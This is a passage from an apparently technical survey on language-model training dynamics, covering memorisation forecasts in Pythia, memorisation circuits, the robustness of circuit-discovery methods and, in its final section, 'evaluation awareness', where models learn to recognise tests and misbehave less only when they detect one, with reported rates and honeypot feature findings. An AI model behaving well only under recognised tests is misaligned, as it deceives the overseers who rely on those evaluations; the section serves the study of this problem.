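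Tirumala and colleagues measured forgetting by training a model once on a batch of held-out text and then returning to the ordinary training data. The share of the batch that the model predicted correctly fell quickly at first and then levelled off, remaining higher in larger models. They conclude that larger models forget less. But a larger model would also predict more of that text correctly if it had never trained on it, so memory may not account for all of the share that remains.

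In many of these experiments, the model's perplexity on the batch kept rising after its share of correct guesses had levelled off. The top guesses stayed the same while the model became less confident in them. Even among behavioural scores, then, the choice of score can affect whether forgetting appears to have stopped.

### Forecasting which passages a model will memorise

Biderman and colleagues wanted to know whether a developer could predict, before paying for a large training run, which passages the model would memorise. They used a smaller model, or an early checkpoint of the large one, as a predictor. If the predictor reproduced a passage, they predicted that the finished model would too. Precision is the share of these predictions that were correct. Recall is the share of the finished model's memorised passages that the predictor had also memorised.

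The table gives results for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. The compute figures are based on the usual estimate that training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens.

| Predictor | Share of the full training compute | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M model, fully trained | 0.6% | 96% | 20% |
| 1.4B model, fully trained | 12% | 93% | 55% |
| 6.9B model, fully trained | 58% | 88% | 80% |
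| 12B model, early checkpoint | 16% | 92% | 50% |
| 12B model, later checkpoint | 72% | 92% | 81% |
| 12B model, late checkpoint | 86% | 94% | 92% |

The checkpoint figures cover only text that the earliest checkpoint had already seen. Precision is high throughout, but recall is poor until the developer has spent most of the budget. Recall matters more for someone trying to keep private text out of a model's output, because a false alarm wastes only a cheap trial run, while a missed passage may not be discovered until after the expensive full run. An earlier draft of the paper reported much higher recall for the checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code.

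Biderman and colleagues suggested placing sensitive text near the start of training, so that developers could use an early checkpoint to predict whether the final model would memorise it. They relied on a finding that a passage's position in the training order did not affect memorisation. According to the position paper by Biderman, Khan and colleagues, later work with better methods found that models are more likely to memorise text that appears later in training. Moving a passage to the start would therefore also change the outcome the developer is trying to forecast. The position paper still lists predicting whether a model will memorise a particular passage as an open problem.

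### Three ways to reproduce a passage

A model can get a perfect score on a passage without having stored it. If the prompt is "1, 2, 3, 4" and so on, continuing correctly requires only counting. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, sorted the passages that Pythia models reproduced into three groups:

- recitation, for passages with at least six copies in the training text, such as software licences and Bible verses
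- reconstruction, for passages that follow a simple repeating or counting pattern
- recollection, for everything else, which the model reproduces despite having seen few exact copies

Recitation accounts for most reproduced passages at every model size, but recollection grows fastest, from 4.5% of these passages in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.3% in the largest. Reconstruction hardly increases with size, so the smallest models extend simple patterns almost as well as the largest.

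The mix of recitation, reconstruction and recollection also changes during training. In the 12-billion-parameter model, recitation's share falls as the total rises, so repeated exposure to much-copied text cannot explain all of the growth. Recollection gains the most until about 86% of the way through training, when reconstruction suddenly increases. Prashanth and colleagues suspect that the model has learned more complex patterns by then, but they did not test this. The total count hides these changes, just as an average over easy and hard grammar items hides what a model has learned.

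The groups also differ in what makes a passage memorable. Extra copies make recollection more likely, but matter little beyond five. Rare tokens make recollection less likely. An unusual prompt generally helps, perhaps because only one continuation follows it, but it doesn't help with reconstruction. Prashanth and colleagues predicted memorisation more accurately with a separate statistical model for each group than with one model for all passages, except in the recollection group, where precision was low.

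All of this comes from outputs and the training text, without any analysis of the model's internals. The recollection group is the weak point because it contains whatever the other two definitions leave out. Many of its passages are legal or religious texts, which a model may have seen in dozens of slightly different versions.

### Comparing twin models

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested directly how many exposures memorisation takes. They continued training a Pythia checkpoint twice on the original data. In one run, they replaced a few training sequences with new passages at chosen intervals. The passages came from web pages published after Pythia's training text was collected, so the other run shows what the model would have done without seeing them.

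Pythia-6.9B reproduced at most about 12 tokens of a passage it had seen once, and only about 5 when the passage's words were in random order. These figures are from batches of 128 sequences, and the effect of a single exposure shrank as batches grew. Since Pythia's training used batches of 1,024, Huang and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that models with fewer than 6.9 billion parameters memorise an arbitrary passage after one exposure.

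They also examined passages that Pythia-6.9B seemed to have memorised from very few copies. They classified these by hand as templates (54%), variants of other text (21%), repeating or counting sequences (17%) and combinations of common patterns (8%). Some had near-copies in the data that an exact search would miss. In other cases, a checkpoint from before the passage appeared in training could already produce it, which can be checked from outputs alone.

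Next, Huang and colleagues inserted the same passages at steps 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000. Later checkpoints memorised longer stretches after the same number of exposures, even when the words were in random order. A rising memorisation curve therefore reflects both more exposure and a greater ability to memorise. Three checkpoints show only roughly how that ability changes. Biderman, Khan and colleagues cite other work in which models absorbed text most readily 10 to 20% of the way through training, which falls between the second and third of these checkpoints.

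To find out how the model produces a memorised passage, Huang and colleagues replaced its internal values at one token of the prompt with values from random text. Only some tokens of the continuation depended on the prompt, whereas all of them should have if the prompt unlocked a stored passage as a whole. The model produced the others by ordinary prediction, much as a person who has forgotten a sentence can still guess "States" after "the United". Because each replacement affected only one position, a token that did not change might still depend on information that several prompt tokens carry. But according to Biderman, Khan and colleagues, when a further experiment exchanged internal values between models, more than half of the interventions that produced a memorised token did so with the token relying only on components for general language modelling.

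### Starting and continuing memorised text

Huang and colleagues' results suggest that starting to recite a passage and continuing it could be different processes. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for a circuit for each. They studied GPT-Neo-125M, a small open model, and 4,047 Wikipedia passages that it reproduced perfectly from a 50-token prompt.

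They shortened each prompt until the model no longer followed the passage. One passage has a full stop after "is a South Korean fencer", but with slightly too little context the model predicts "who". They compared such a prompt with a similar sentence after which the model does predict a full stop, to find the circuit that starts memorised text. To find the circuit that continues it, they added the next token from the passage to one prompt and the model's prediction to the other. They scored the connections with EAP-IG, the gradient method that Tigges and colleagues also used.

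The starting circuit had 141 connections, or 0.43% of the model's total, and the smallest continuing circuit had only 14. Lasy and colleagues then tested each circuit on the other task. Corrupting the starting circuit while the model continued memorised text reduced the share of correct next tokens from 97% to 12%. The continuing circuits transferred much less well. Even one with 141 connections reached a faithfulness of only about 0.7 on the starting task, so size alone does not explain the difference. Lasy and colleagues conclude that circuits that start memorised text can also continue it, but not the reverse.

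The evidence is preliminary. The comparison sentence for the starting task comes from text the model has not memorised, so the circuit for that task may partly be for choosing a full stop over "who". Both circuits also performed badly when Lasy and colleagues replaced internal values with zeros or averages instead of values from the paired sentences. The work covers one small model, studied only after training, so it cannot show which circuit forms first.

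### Dividing memorisation among steps and parameters

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) followed memorisation through the training of six Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They chose 128 passages for each model, excluding code and simple repeating patterns. The finished model reproduces half of these passages exactly, and this half was split equally between recitation and recollection. The other half were controls that the model doesn't reproduce, again split between those with many copies and those with few.

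Their method divides the change in a passage's loss at each training step among everything that moved the parameters in that step. A step has several sources of movement: each training sequence in the batch, the momentum left over from earlier steps, and weight decay. If $u^{\rho}$ is the movement that source $\rho$ contributes (with the sign reversed, because training subtracts it), then source $\rho$ changes the loss on passage $x$ by

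$$-\,\Phi(x)^\top u^{\rho} \;=\; -\,\lVert \Phi(x)\rVert \,\lVert u^{\rho}\rVert \cos\big(\Phi(x), u^{\rho}\big).$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the gradient of the passage's loss, averaged along the straight line from the old parameters to the new ones. Averaging along the line makes the contributions add up exactly to the total change.

The length of $\Phi(x)$ measures how sensitive the passage's loss is to changes in the parameters, and the length of $u^{\rho}$ measures how far the source moves them. The cosine, or alignment, measures how much the direction of that movement helps with this passage. With a sensitivity of 2, a movement of 0.1 and an alignment of 0.35, the loss falls by 2 × 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.07. If the alignment is negative, the loss rises and the model forgets a little of the passage. Because the formula is a sum over parameters, we can also split the change in loss by layer or by individual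 parameter.

Eichin and colleagues could not apply this to the actual training run, because Pythia has far fewer checkpoints than training steps. They instead simulated one step at each checkpoint they analysed, using a batch of real training text with the chosen passages added. They had to leave out momentum and estimate another part of the optimiser's state, because Pythia's developers released neither. The results therefore show what a passage would have contributed at a given checkpoint, whether or not it appeared in training at that point.

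### How early does memorisation begin?

In Pythia-1B, the loss on recited passages separated from the loss on the controls by step 256, and the loss on recollected passages did so by step 1,000, both within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model's top prediction was correct for more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised continuations, nearly twice the share for the controls. Scores on the grammar benchmark BLiMP first plateaued at about the same time, so Eichin and colleagues conclude that memorisation develops alongside basic language ability.

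Like any all-or-nothing score, the strict test registers this progress late, because it requires all 32 tokens to be right. Its strictness also makes it fragile. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10 to 20% of the passages on the published list of memorised text, probably because of tiny numerical differences between computers.

But a model can predict a passage well early in training without having memorised it. The recollected passages have at most five exact copies in the training text. If those copies are spread evenly, no more than about one passage in twenty will have appeared by step 1,000, and fewer than half by step 10,000. Most of their early lead over the controls must therefore come from general predictability or from similar text. The early onset is stronger evidence of memory for recited passages, which have more copies. For both groups, a pair of training runs with and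 without a passage, as in Huang and colleagues' study, could separate memory from predictability.

### Why some text needs repeating

Differences in alignment may explain why models need many copies of some passages, but few of others, to memorise them. Through most of training, a step on a recited passage had an alignment of 0.3 to 0.4 with that passage's own loss, compared with about 0.25 for recollected passages and 0.18 for controls. So a step on a memorised passage does more to help the model memorise it than a step on a control does for the control.

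From step 256 onwards, training on the rest of the text raised the loss on recited passages, mainly through the lower layers, as did weight decay. The other text had almost no effect on recollected passages on average. Eichin and colleagues infer that the model keeps partly overwriting recited text and has to learn it again from further copies, while recollected text is stored where other training hardly disturbs it. Counting copies could not provide this explanation. It is incomplete, however, because other training also had almost no effect on the controls, which the model never memorised.

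The overwriting was weaker in larger models, which would explain Tirumala and colleagues' finding that they forget less. Eichin and colleagues' results contradict the claim that larger models memorise faster, though the two studies measured memorisation differently.

### Do internal features improve the forecast?

Eichin and colleagues used a linear classifier to predict at each checkpoint which of the 128 passages the finished model would memorise. They tested the classifier with the passage's loss alone, which needs only the model's outputs, then with five features from their decomposition, and then with both together. Guessing would score 50%.

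| Features at step 10,000 | Pythia-1B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss alone | 84.4% | 77.3% |
| Loss and internal features | 90.6% | 88.3% |

In Pythia-1B, the internal features alone reach 75.0%, less than the loss alone. Adding them to the loss classifies eight more of the 128 passages correctly, a modest gain from a small sample. The gain of 14 passages in the 6.9-billion-parameter model is more persuasive. Larger models also predict the controls better, so loss separates the two groups less clearly. The loss-only classifier matches the combined one only at the final checkpoint.

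These accuracies are not comparable with the precision and recall of the earlier forecasts, because half of the test passages were memorised and the share in a training corpus would be much smaller. If it were one in a hundred, a classifier that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of passage would raise about 11 false alarms for every memorised passage it correctly identified. Eichin and colleagues say that computing the features for a whole corpus is infeasible, and they present the classifier as a check on their explanation.

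### Removing a few early parameters

The decomposition also ranks individual parameters by how much they helped the model learn the memorised passages. Eichin and colleagues removed the highest-ranked ones from the finished model by setting them to zero. When the ranking used only checkpoints up to step 2,000, removing one in 5,000 parameters of Pythia-1B reduced the number of passages it reproduced exactly to almost zero. When the ranking included later checkpoints, removing one in 50,000 was enough. The smaller removals raised the loss on control passages by less than 0.1.

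So parameters that matter in the first 1.4% of training still matter at the end, unlike the attention head that first carried grammatical number in subject-verb agreement. But a large influence score did not always mean that a parameter was specific to memorisation. The input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens, had some of the largest scores, yet removing the top-ranked embedding parameters damaged the model's predictions in general as much as its memory, so Eichin and colleagues excluded them.

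The strict test probably makes the removal look more complete than it is. If an intervention lowers the accuracy on each token from 100% to 95%, and the errors are independent, the model will reproduce only 19% of the passages exactly but will still reproduce most of their content. The ranking and the test also used the same 64 memorised passages, so it is unclear whether the removed parameters matter for other memorised text.

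In models of up to 1 billion parameters, removing one attention head had a similar effect. Without head 0 in the first layer, Pythia-1B reproduced only six of the passages, but its loss on the controls rose by about 0.25, which multiplies perplexity by roughly 1.3. A first-layer head that affects ordinary text this much may well contribute to general processing rather than store passages. The same search found no such head in models of 1.4 billion parameters or more.

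### Preventing memorisation and removing it

The behavioural forecast is often good enough for a developer who can still change the training data. If a small model already recites a patient's record, the large one almost certainly will too, and the developer can delete the record without knowing which parameters would have stored it. Counting copies also helps, because most text that models memorise verbatim is repeated many times in the training data. But a small model's failure to recite a passage is only weak evidence that the large one won't. Examining internal features might reveal some of the cases that testing outputs would miss, at least for a short list of sensitive passages, though nobody has yet tested this on a realistic mix of text.

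A developer can block a model from outputting exact copies of text it has memorised. Biderman and colleagues describe a method that always does this but is easy to get around, for example by prompting the model for a slightly altered version. Removing the text from the model itself requires some knowledge of how the model produces it. Lasy and colleagues suggest that a small trigger circuit may start the recitation while the content is spread through the model. If so, disabling the trigger could leave the content available to a different prompt. Huang and colleagues tested existing removal methods for such failures and found that they often left memorised information in place while making the model worse. Eichin and colleagues' method, which removes a few parameters, has not yet been tested in this way.

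## How far can findings about internals be trusted?

A learning curve is consistent with several mechanisms because it reduces a model's behaviour to one number. A sceptic can make the same objection to circuits. Researchers accept a circuit because it scores well on tests such as faithfulness, and those scores are also numbers, calculated from the outputs of an altered model. If several circuits pass the same tests, looking inside the model still doesn't settle which mechanism it uses. There is good evidence for this objection, and it is most serious for studies that compare one checkpoint with the next.

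### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched for competing explanations of networks small enough to check almost every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible part of the network with the rest removed, and 85 of these parts, called circuits, computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR. On average, about 536 readings per circuit fitted the neurons' activity, or more than 45,000 in all.

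Méloux and colleagues also tried starting from the algorithm. There are many ways to compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They took two candidate formulas and looked for neurons that matched each formula's intermediate steps. They tested the matches with a form of activation patching, in which swapping in a neuron's value from another input had to change the output exactly as changing the corresponding step would. Both formulas passed perfectly, and there were 159 different ways in total to map them onto the network.

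As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates.

These counts probably overstate the problem for language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, so there is little data to rule out a wrong explanation, while a circuit in a language model has to work on hundreds of varied sentences. Two circuits also count as different even if one merely includes a spare neuron. But language models are vastly larger, and Méloux and colleagues reasonably argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with size should show why.

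Whether it matters that two explanations fit the same model depends on the claim. Someone who wants to edit a finished model needs an explanation that predicts the result of the edit, and both may do that equally well. The ambiguity matters more for a claim that the model changed its algorithm during training. If both algorithms fit the checkpoints before and after the apparent switch, the switch may be only a change in the researcher's description.

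### The ablation partly defines the task

Wang and colleagues reported that their John-and-Mary circuit kept 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference when they replaced everything outside it with averages. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with other reasonable methods. Cutting individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score. In one version the median was well above 100%, which means the circuit alone gave the right name a larger lead than the whole model did. Using values from a single other sentence instead of an average lowered the score. The seven earlier circuit studies they compared had each used a different method.

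A circuit's score, which is its logit difference as a percentage of the full model's, can even depend on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.4. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 83%, but averaging the two separate percentages, 75% and 400%, gives 238%. On some real sentences, the score reached tens of thousands of percent.

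*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found that these extreme scores are mostly harmless. They tend to come from sentences where the full model barely prefers one answer over the other, so the calculation divides by a number close to zero. The actual gap between the circuit's output and the model's tends to be smaller on those sentences than on others.

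Methods can also give different results because they measure different things. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that was compiled from a written program, so its algorithm is known. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". The only useful information carried by one of its connections is the position of each character. Setting that connection to zero breaks the program, but replacing its value with one from another text has no effect, since the positions are the same in every text. The connection therefore counts as part of the circuit when it is ablated with zeros, but not when it is ablated with values from another text.

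The same choice arises in the John-and-Mary task. Mean ablation isolates how the model selects the right name once it is going to produce a name, while zero ablation also includes how it predicts that a name comes next. Either question is legitimate, but a faithfulness score means little unless the ablation method is stated, and scores from two checkpoints are comparable only if the method was the same.

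### The same search on different prompts

EAP-IG, the gradient method that Tigges and colleagues ran at every checkpoint, is also sensitive to the choice of prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) made 100 new datasets by sampling the original prompts with replacement, then repeated the search on each. Across GPT-2 small, two versions of Llama-3.2-1B and three tasks, the circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their edges.

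Some of this variation is in the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues patched each edge directly in GPT-2 small, its effect varied between prompts by about half its average size. The simpler gradient method, EAP, was noisier, and the variation was often larger than the average effect. The search then ranks the edges and keeps those above a cutoff, so a small change in an edge's average can add it to the circuit or remove it.

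The settings of the search can matter even more. On the Greater-Than task, two settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 edges in the instruction-tuned Llama model. Each circuit's predictions differed from the full model's on about a fifth of the prompts, so the circuits were equally good, but they shared only three edges (an overlap of 0.086). This is the closest thing to the XOR result in a real language model, although the two settings also used different ablations and so measured slightly different things. On the other two tasks, the predictions of this model's circuits differed from its own on more than two-thirds of the prompts, so the instability of those circuits is weak evidence about whether good circuits are unstable.

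Méloux and colleagues are careful to say that unstable results do not prove that a model has many equally valid circuits, because more prompts or better estimates might reduce the variation. Wu and colleagues reduced some of it with a method called CEAP. EAP-IG multiplies the average slope of the task score by the total change in an internal value. CEAP instead multiplies the slope at each blend of the two prompts by the change that takes place at that step:

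$$\text{EAP-IG: } \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k, \qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,\big(a^{k+1}-a^k\big).$$

Here $a^k$ is the internal value at blend $k$, and $g_k$ is the slope there. Suppose the score rises by 1 as the value goes from 0 to 1, then stays level. If the value goes 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 over five steps, the slope is 1 at the first blend and 0 at the next four. EAP-IG gives 3/5 × 1, or 0.6, while CEAP gives the true effect of 1. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, the circuits CEAP found from different samples of prompts overlapped with one another at least as much as those EAP-IG found, and often more.

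A better method did not remove the differences between sentence templates. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each agreement sentence in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no edges in common, although circuits within each group shared many. They conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase any task in endless ways. The low overlap between groups is hard to reconcile with the average overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues report for paraphrased prompts. One possible reason is that Méloux and colleagues averaged edge scores over a whole dataset before choosing a circuit, which could blend the circuits for several templates. Until someone resolves this, it is safest to treat a circuit found with "The key to the cabinet" as a finding only about sentences of that form.

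### Parts that make up for an ablated one

Ablation can also make an important part look unimportant, as it did with GPT-2 small's name movers, because other heads can make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported it for whole attention layers during factual recall and called it surprising, since a model in normal use never loses a layer and so should not need a backup.

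Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair on ordinary text in several model families. They ablated individual attention heads and compared the drop in the correct token's logit with the head's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to that logit. If a head adds 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens, ablating a helpful head even raised the logit.

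Perhaps 30% of the repair after a head was removed required no change in what the model's other parts did. Before a model calculates its logits, it divides the residual stream by its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division magnifies everything that is left.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) find the backups by measuring each head's ablation effect twice, first with the main heads in place and then with them removed, and looking for heads whose effect grows. In their set-up, removing GPT-2 small's three name movers lowered the logit difference, initially 2.57, by 0.28. Removing the eight known backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of all the heads' separate effects. Their method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model.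 Removing other sets of three heads did similar damage but did not reveal the backups. To use the method, researchers must already know the main heads.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups lie idle until something breaks. They argue that many of these parts oppose the main signal all the time, so removing the signal also removes the opposition. To test this, they changed the signal by degrees. They asked instruction-tuned models whether statements were true, found one or two neurons that carried about half of the answer, and set those neurons to a strength $\lambda$. A value of 1 is normal, 0 carries no information about the answer, and −1 is the value for the opposite answer. A later part's contribution to the right answer was close to a straight line:

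$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

Suppose a part contributes 1 on its own and has a $\gamma$ of −3. It normally contributes −2, which counts against the right answer. When the signal is removed, it contributes +1. To a researcher who only ablated the signal, the part would seem to compensate for the loss, even though the rule that determines its contribution never changed.

In models from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, 68 of 81 later parts responded reliably in this way, and 52 of them opposed the signal. Seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test in GPT-2 small's John-and-Mary circuit also followed the line, all with a negative $\gamma$. This is good evidence for gradual compensation in these cases. But the researchers chose the 81 parts because those parts wrote words related to truth or falsehood, and the line holds only for signals within the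 normal range.

An ablation score can fall during training for two reasons. If ablating a head removes 50% of a behaviour at one checkpoint and 10% at a later one, the head may contribute less to the behaviour, or other parts of the model may have developed that compensate for its removal. In Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues had evidence beyond the falling score, because a second head became important at the same time and the neurons' influence moved to it.

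### Errors that appear only over training

Tigges and colleagues warn that circuits found before a model can do a task mean little, and circuits can still be unreliable while the behaviour is weak. Wu and colleagues found that on sentences where the model's preference is weak, importance is spread over more edges, so a circuit of a given size captures less of the total. If this also holds across checkpoints, a circuit could seem to shrink during training only because the model's preference had grown stronger. This can't explain the shrinking agreement circuit in Pythia-1b, because the model's average preference for the right verb was already 3.21 at step 2,000, compared with 3.48 at the end.

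Researchers make a different error if they choose the important heads in the finished model and trace them backwards through training. On the John-and-Mary task, this would have found only the suppressing head, and the early model would have seemed to have no mechanism for the task yet. Dahiya and Blondin found the harmful copying heads because they searched the early checkpoint separately. Searching only an early checkpoint and tracing forwards would miss the suppressing head. Researchers therefore need to search again at each stage they want to describe.

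Running a new circuit search at each checkpoint adds noise to the comparison between checkpoints. Suppose two searches on the same checkpoint, each with its own sample of prompts, find circuits with an overlap of 0.70, and searches on two successive checkpoints find circuits with an overlap of 0.68. If each circuit has 100 edges, and overlap is the number of shared edges divided by the number of distinct edges in the two circuits combined, the first pair shares about 82 edges and the second about 81. Nearly all of the apparent turnover between checkpoints also occurs when the model has not changed, so the comparison does not show development.

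An overlap of 0.40 between the checkpoints, or about 57 shared edges, would suggest a real change if repeated searches on a single checkpoint rarely gave an overlap that low. Establishing this takes more than one pair of searches, because the overlap varies from pair to pair. The repeats also have to use different prompts. EAP-IG is deterministic, so running it twice on the same prompts gives an overlap of 1, and any difference between checkpoints would then look like a real change.

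The 0.68 also doesn't show that the circuit stayed the same. If a circuit replaced 1% of its edges at each of 50 checkpoints, each change would be too small to distinguish from noise, but half the edges could be different by the end. Comparing distant checkpoints would reveal this.

The bootstrap experiment's average of 0.561 shows that the noise can be larger than in this example. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. Applying this test at all 154 Pythia checkpoints would take at least 15,400 searches for one task in one model. Measuring the noise at a few checkpoints spread over training would take far fewer, though the noise may be greater early on, when the behaviour is weak.

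### What the safeguards rule out

Careful studies use several safeguards, each of which deals with a particular error.

| Safeguard | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting parts on some prompts and testing them on others | A part that seemed important by luck | A circuit that works for only one template, unless the templates differ too |
| Testing gradient estimates with real interventions | A part that only the estimate made important | Parts that the estimate ranked too low to be tested |
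| Using several kinds of intervention | An effect of one particular replacement value | Parts that can stand in for one another, unless ablated together |
| Repeating the search with new prompts | Noise that looks like development | Errors that every search shares |
| Using several seeds | A peculiarity of one training run | A peculiarity of the architecture or training text |
| Intervening during training | A change that accompanies learning but does not contribute to it | Side effects of the intervention |

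Testing on separate prompts matters because a search measures so many parts that some will look important by chance. Suppose none of a model's 144 heads has any effect, but each measurement has a typical error of 0.1. The best-looking head will still seem to have an effect of about 0.26, which will disappear on new prompts. Yao and colleagues guard against this by using separate sets of sentence pairs to find and test their circuit. Dahiya and Blondin go further and use names and templates in the final test that do not appear in the sentences from which they calculate the replacement values. Otherwise, the average that replaces a head's output could contain information about the names being tested. Their use of random values at the second "John" shows the benefit of a second kind of intervention, since random values could not have worked by inserting another name.

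Both studies check their main patterns in about ten training runs, but the detailed findings come from fewer. Yao and colleagues traced the final 18-neuron circuit in one run of one model. Dahiya and Blondin used the nine extra runs to check the fall in accuracy and its immediate cause, but transplanted the suppressing head in only three models. Interventions during training are rarer because each one requires a new training run. The best examples, such as penalising syntactic attention in BERT, involve small models.

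### Beyond Pythia and templated sentences

Most of the evidence about mechanisms during training comes from Pythia models, usually with about a billion parameters or fewer, tested on short sentences built from a template. The results may not be typical of larger models or ordinary text.

It is unclear what counts as the same circuit in another model. Trott points out in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 7 to have the same function after retraining. He proposes comparing circuits by what they do, when they develop, which layer they are in, how they connect to other parts of the model, and where they lie in the space of possible parameters. He tried this with heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds for each of four Pythia sizes. The heads developed at very similar times across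 seeds, and somewhat earlier and faster in larger models. He measured only where the heads attended and did not intervene on them, so the result shows when an attention pattern develops more than when a function does.

Work from 2026 covers more architectures. *Architecture, Not Scale* compares Pythia with Qwen2.5, which uses grouped-query attention, a design in which several heads share the same keys and values. Qwen's circuits for the John-and-Mary task, induction and factual recall were concentrated in fewer parts and more stable than Pythia's at similar sizes. In larger Qwen models, factual recall came to depend on a single bottleneck. This suggests circuits do not always become harder to study as models grow. But the two families also differ in their training data, so the comparison can't show that attention design caused the difference. Llama-3.2 also uses grouped-query attention, but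 Méloux and colleagues found its circuits less stable than those of GPT-2 small.

Self-repair appears to be widespread. Ahmad and colleagues tested four model families, and Gong and colleagues applied their own method to eight models from six families other than GPT-2. In all eight, adding the heads the method selected made a circuit more complete than adding the same number of random heads. Random heads are a weak baseline, so this shows that the method finds something useful in each model, but not that it finds all the backup heads.

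The dependence on templates may also be general. Wu and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained with most parameters set to zero, hoping to make circuits smaller and easier to interpret. These models still used different circuits for different templates. The circuits for different templates overlapped more in the sparser models, but so did the circuits for different tasks, so the models may simply have been reusing the few connections they had.

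Nearly all of this newer work examines finished models. There is much less evidence from other model families during training, and it supports general patterns better than particular mechanisms. Dahiya and Blondin, for instance, do not assume that the reversals they found in GPT-2 and OLMo come from the same circuit as the reversal in Pythia.

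## Can falling misbehaviour during training show what a model has learned?

The curves discussed so far measure skills such as grammar and recall. Developers also track how often a model misbehaves in tests while they train it to behave well. A fall in this rate has at least two possible explanations. The model may misbehave less in general, or it may have learned to recognise tests and behave well during them. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness".

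### Two ways to get from 20% to 4%

Let $r$ be the share of tests that the model recognises as tests. The misbehaviour rate that the developer measures is

$$M = r\,m_{\text{rec}} + (1-r)\,m_{\text{unrec}},$$

where $m_{\text{rec}}$ is the rate in recognised tests and $m_{\text{unrec}}$ the rate in the rest. Suppose that $M$ falls from 20% to 4% during training.

| | Tests recognised | Rate when recognised | Rate when not | Measured rate |
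|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0% | – | 20% | 20% |
| End, if behaviour changed | 0% | – | 4% | 4% |
| End, if recognition grew | 80% | 0% | 20% | 4% |

If the model treats real use like a test it doesn't recognise, it will misbehave there 4% of the time on the first account and 20% on the second. Mixtures are also possible. For example, the model might recognise half the tests and misbehave in 8% of the others.

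Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that current models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of behavioural tests to some degree.

### What models write about being tested

The easiest way to estimate $r$ is to count how often a model writes that it is being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports such remarks, or refusals based on them, in about 13% of the conversations generated by an automated auditor, a second model that puts the first into difficult situations.

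Two outside organisations tested early versions before release. The UK AI Security Institute found unprompted remarks of this kind in 16.6% of its scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo Research found unambiguous references to being tested in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. Apollo saw no strategic deception, while comparison models deceived in up to 12% of cases, depending on the task. But in at least some cases the model was more likely to be honest when its reasoning showed it was highly aware of being tested, so Apollo could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the low rate of deception.

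These counts can understate or overstate how well a model recognises tests. A model may recognise a test without writing that it has, or it may come to mention tests more often without getting better at recognising them. When the UK institute asked the model directly whether a situation was a test or real use, the model did about as well as earlier models.

Anthropic also searched text from the later stages of training, when the remarks began to appear, and found them mostly in exercises about high-stakes decisions by an AI agent. It had expanded this part of the training to cover behaviours broadly similar to some that it tests, and it expects that the remarks are related to this change. If so, the same exercises could have taught the model both to behave better and to recognise artificial scenarios, and it would be hard to tell the two effects apart by when they appeared.

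### Which features grew

Anthropic then compared the internals of an early checkpoint from post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) with those of the final model. It trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one checkpoint and confirmed that its features still worked on other checkpoints. For each set of test prompts, it ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen.

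The four features that stood out in tests for harmful behaviour respond to fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and discussions of AI safety. The feature for fake or suspicious content rose more than any other on the "synthetic honeypots", which are invented scenarios that give an AI agent a chance to do something wrong. Anthropic measured features only on the prompts in this set, so the model's own remarks about tests can't explain the rise. Features hardly changed on random documents of the kind used in early training.

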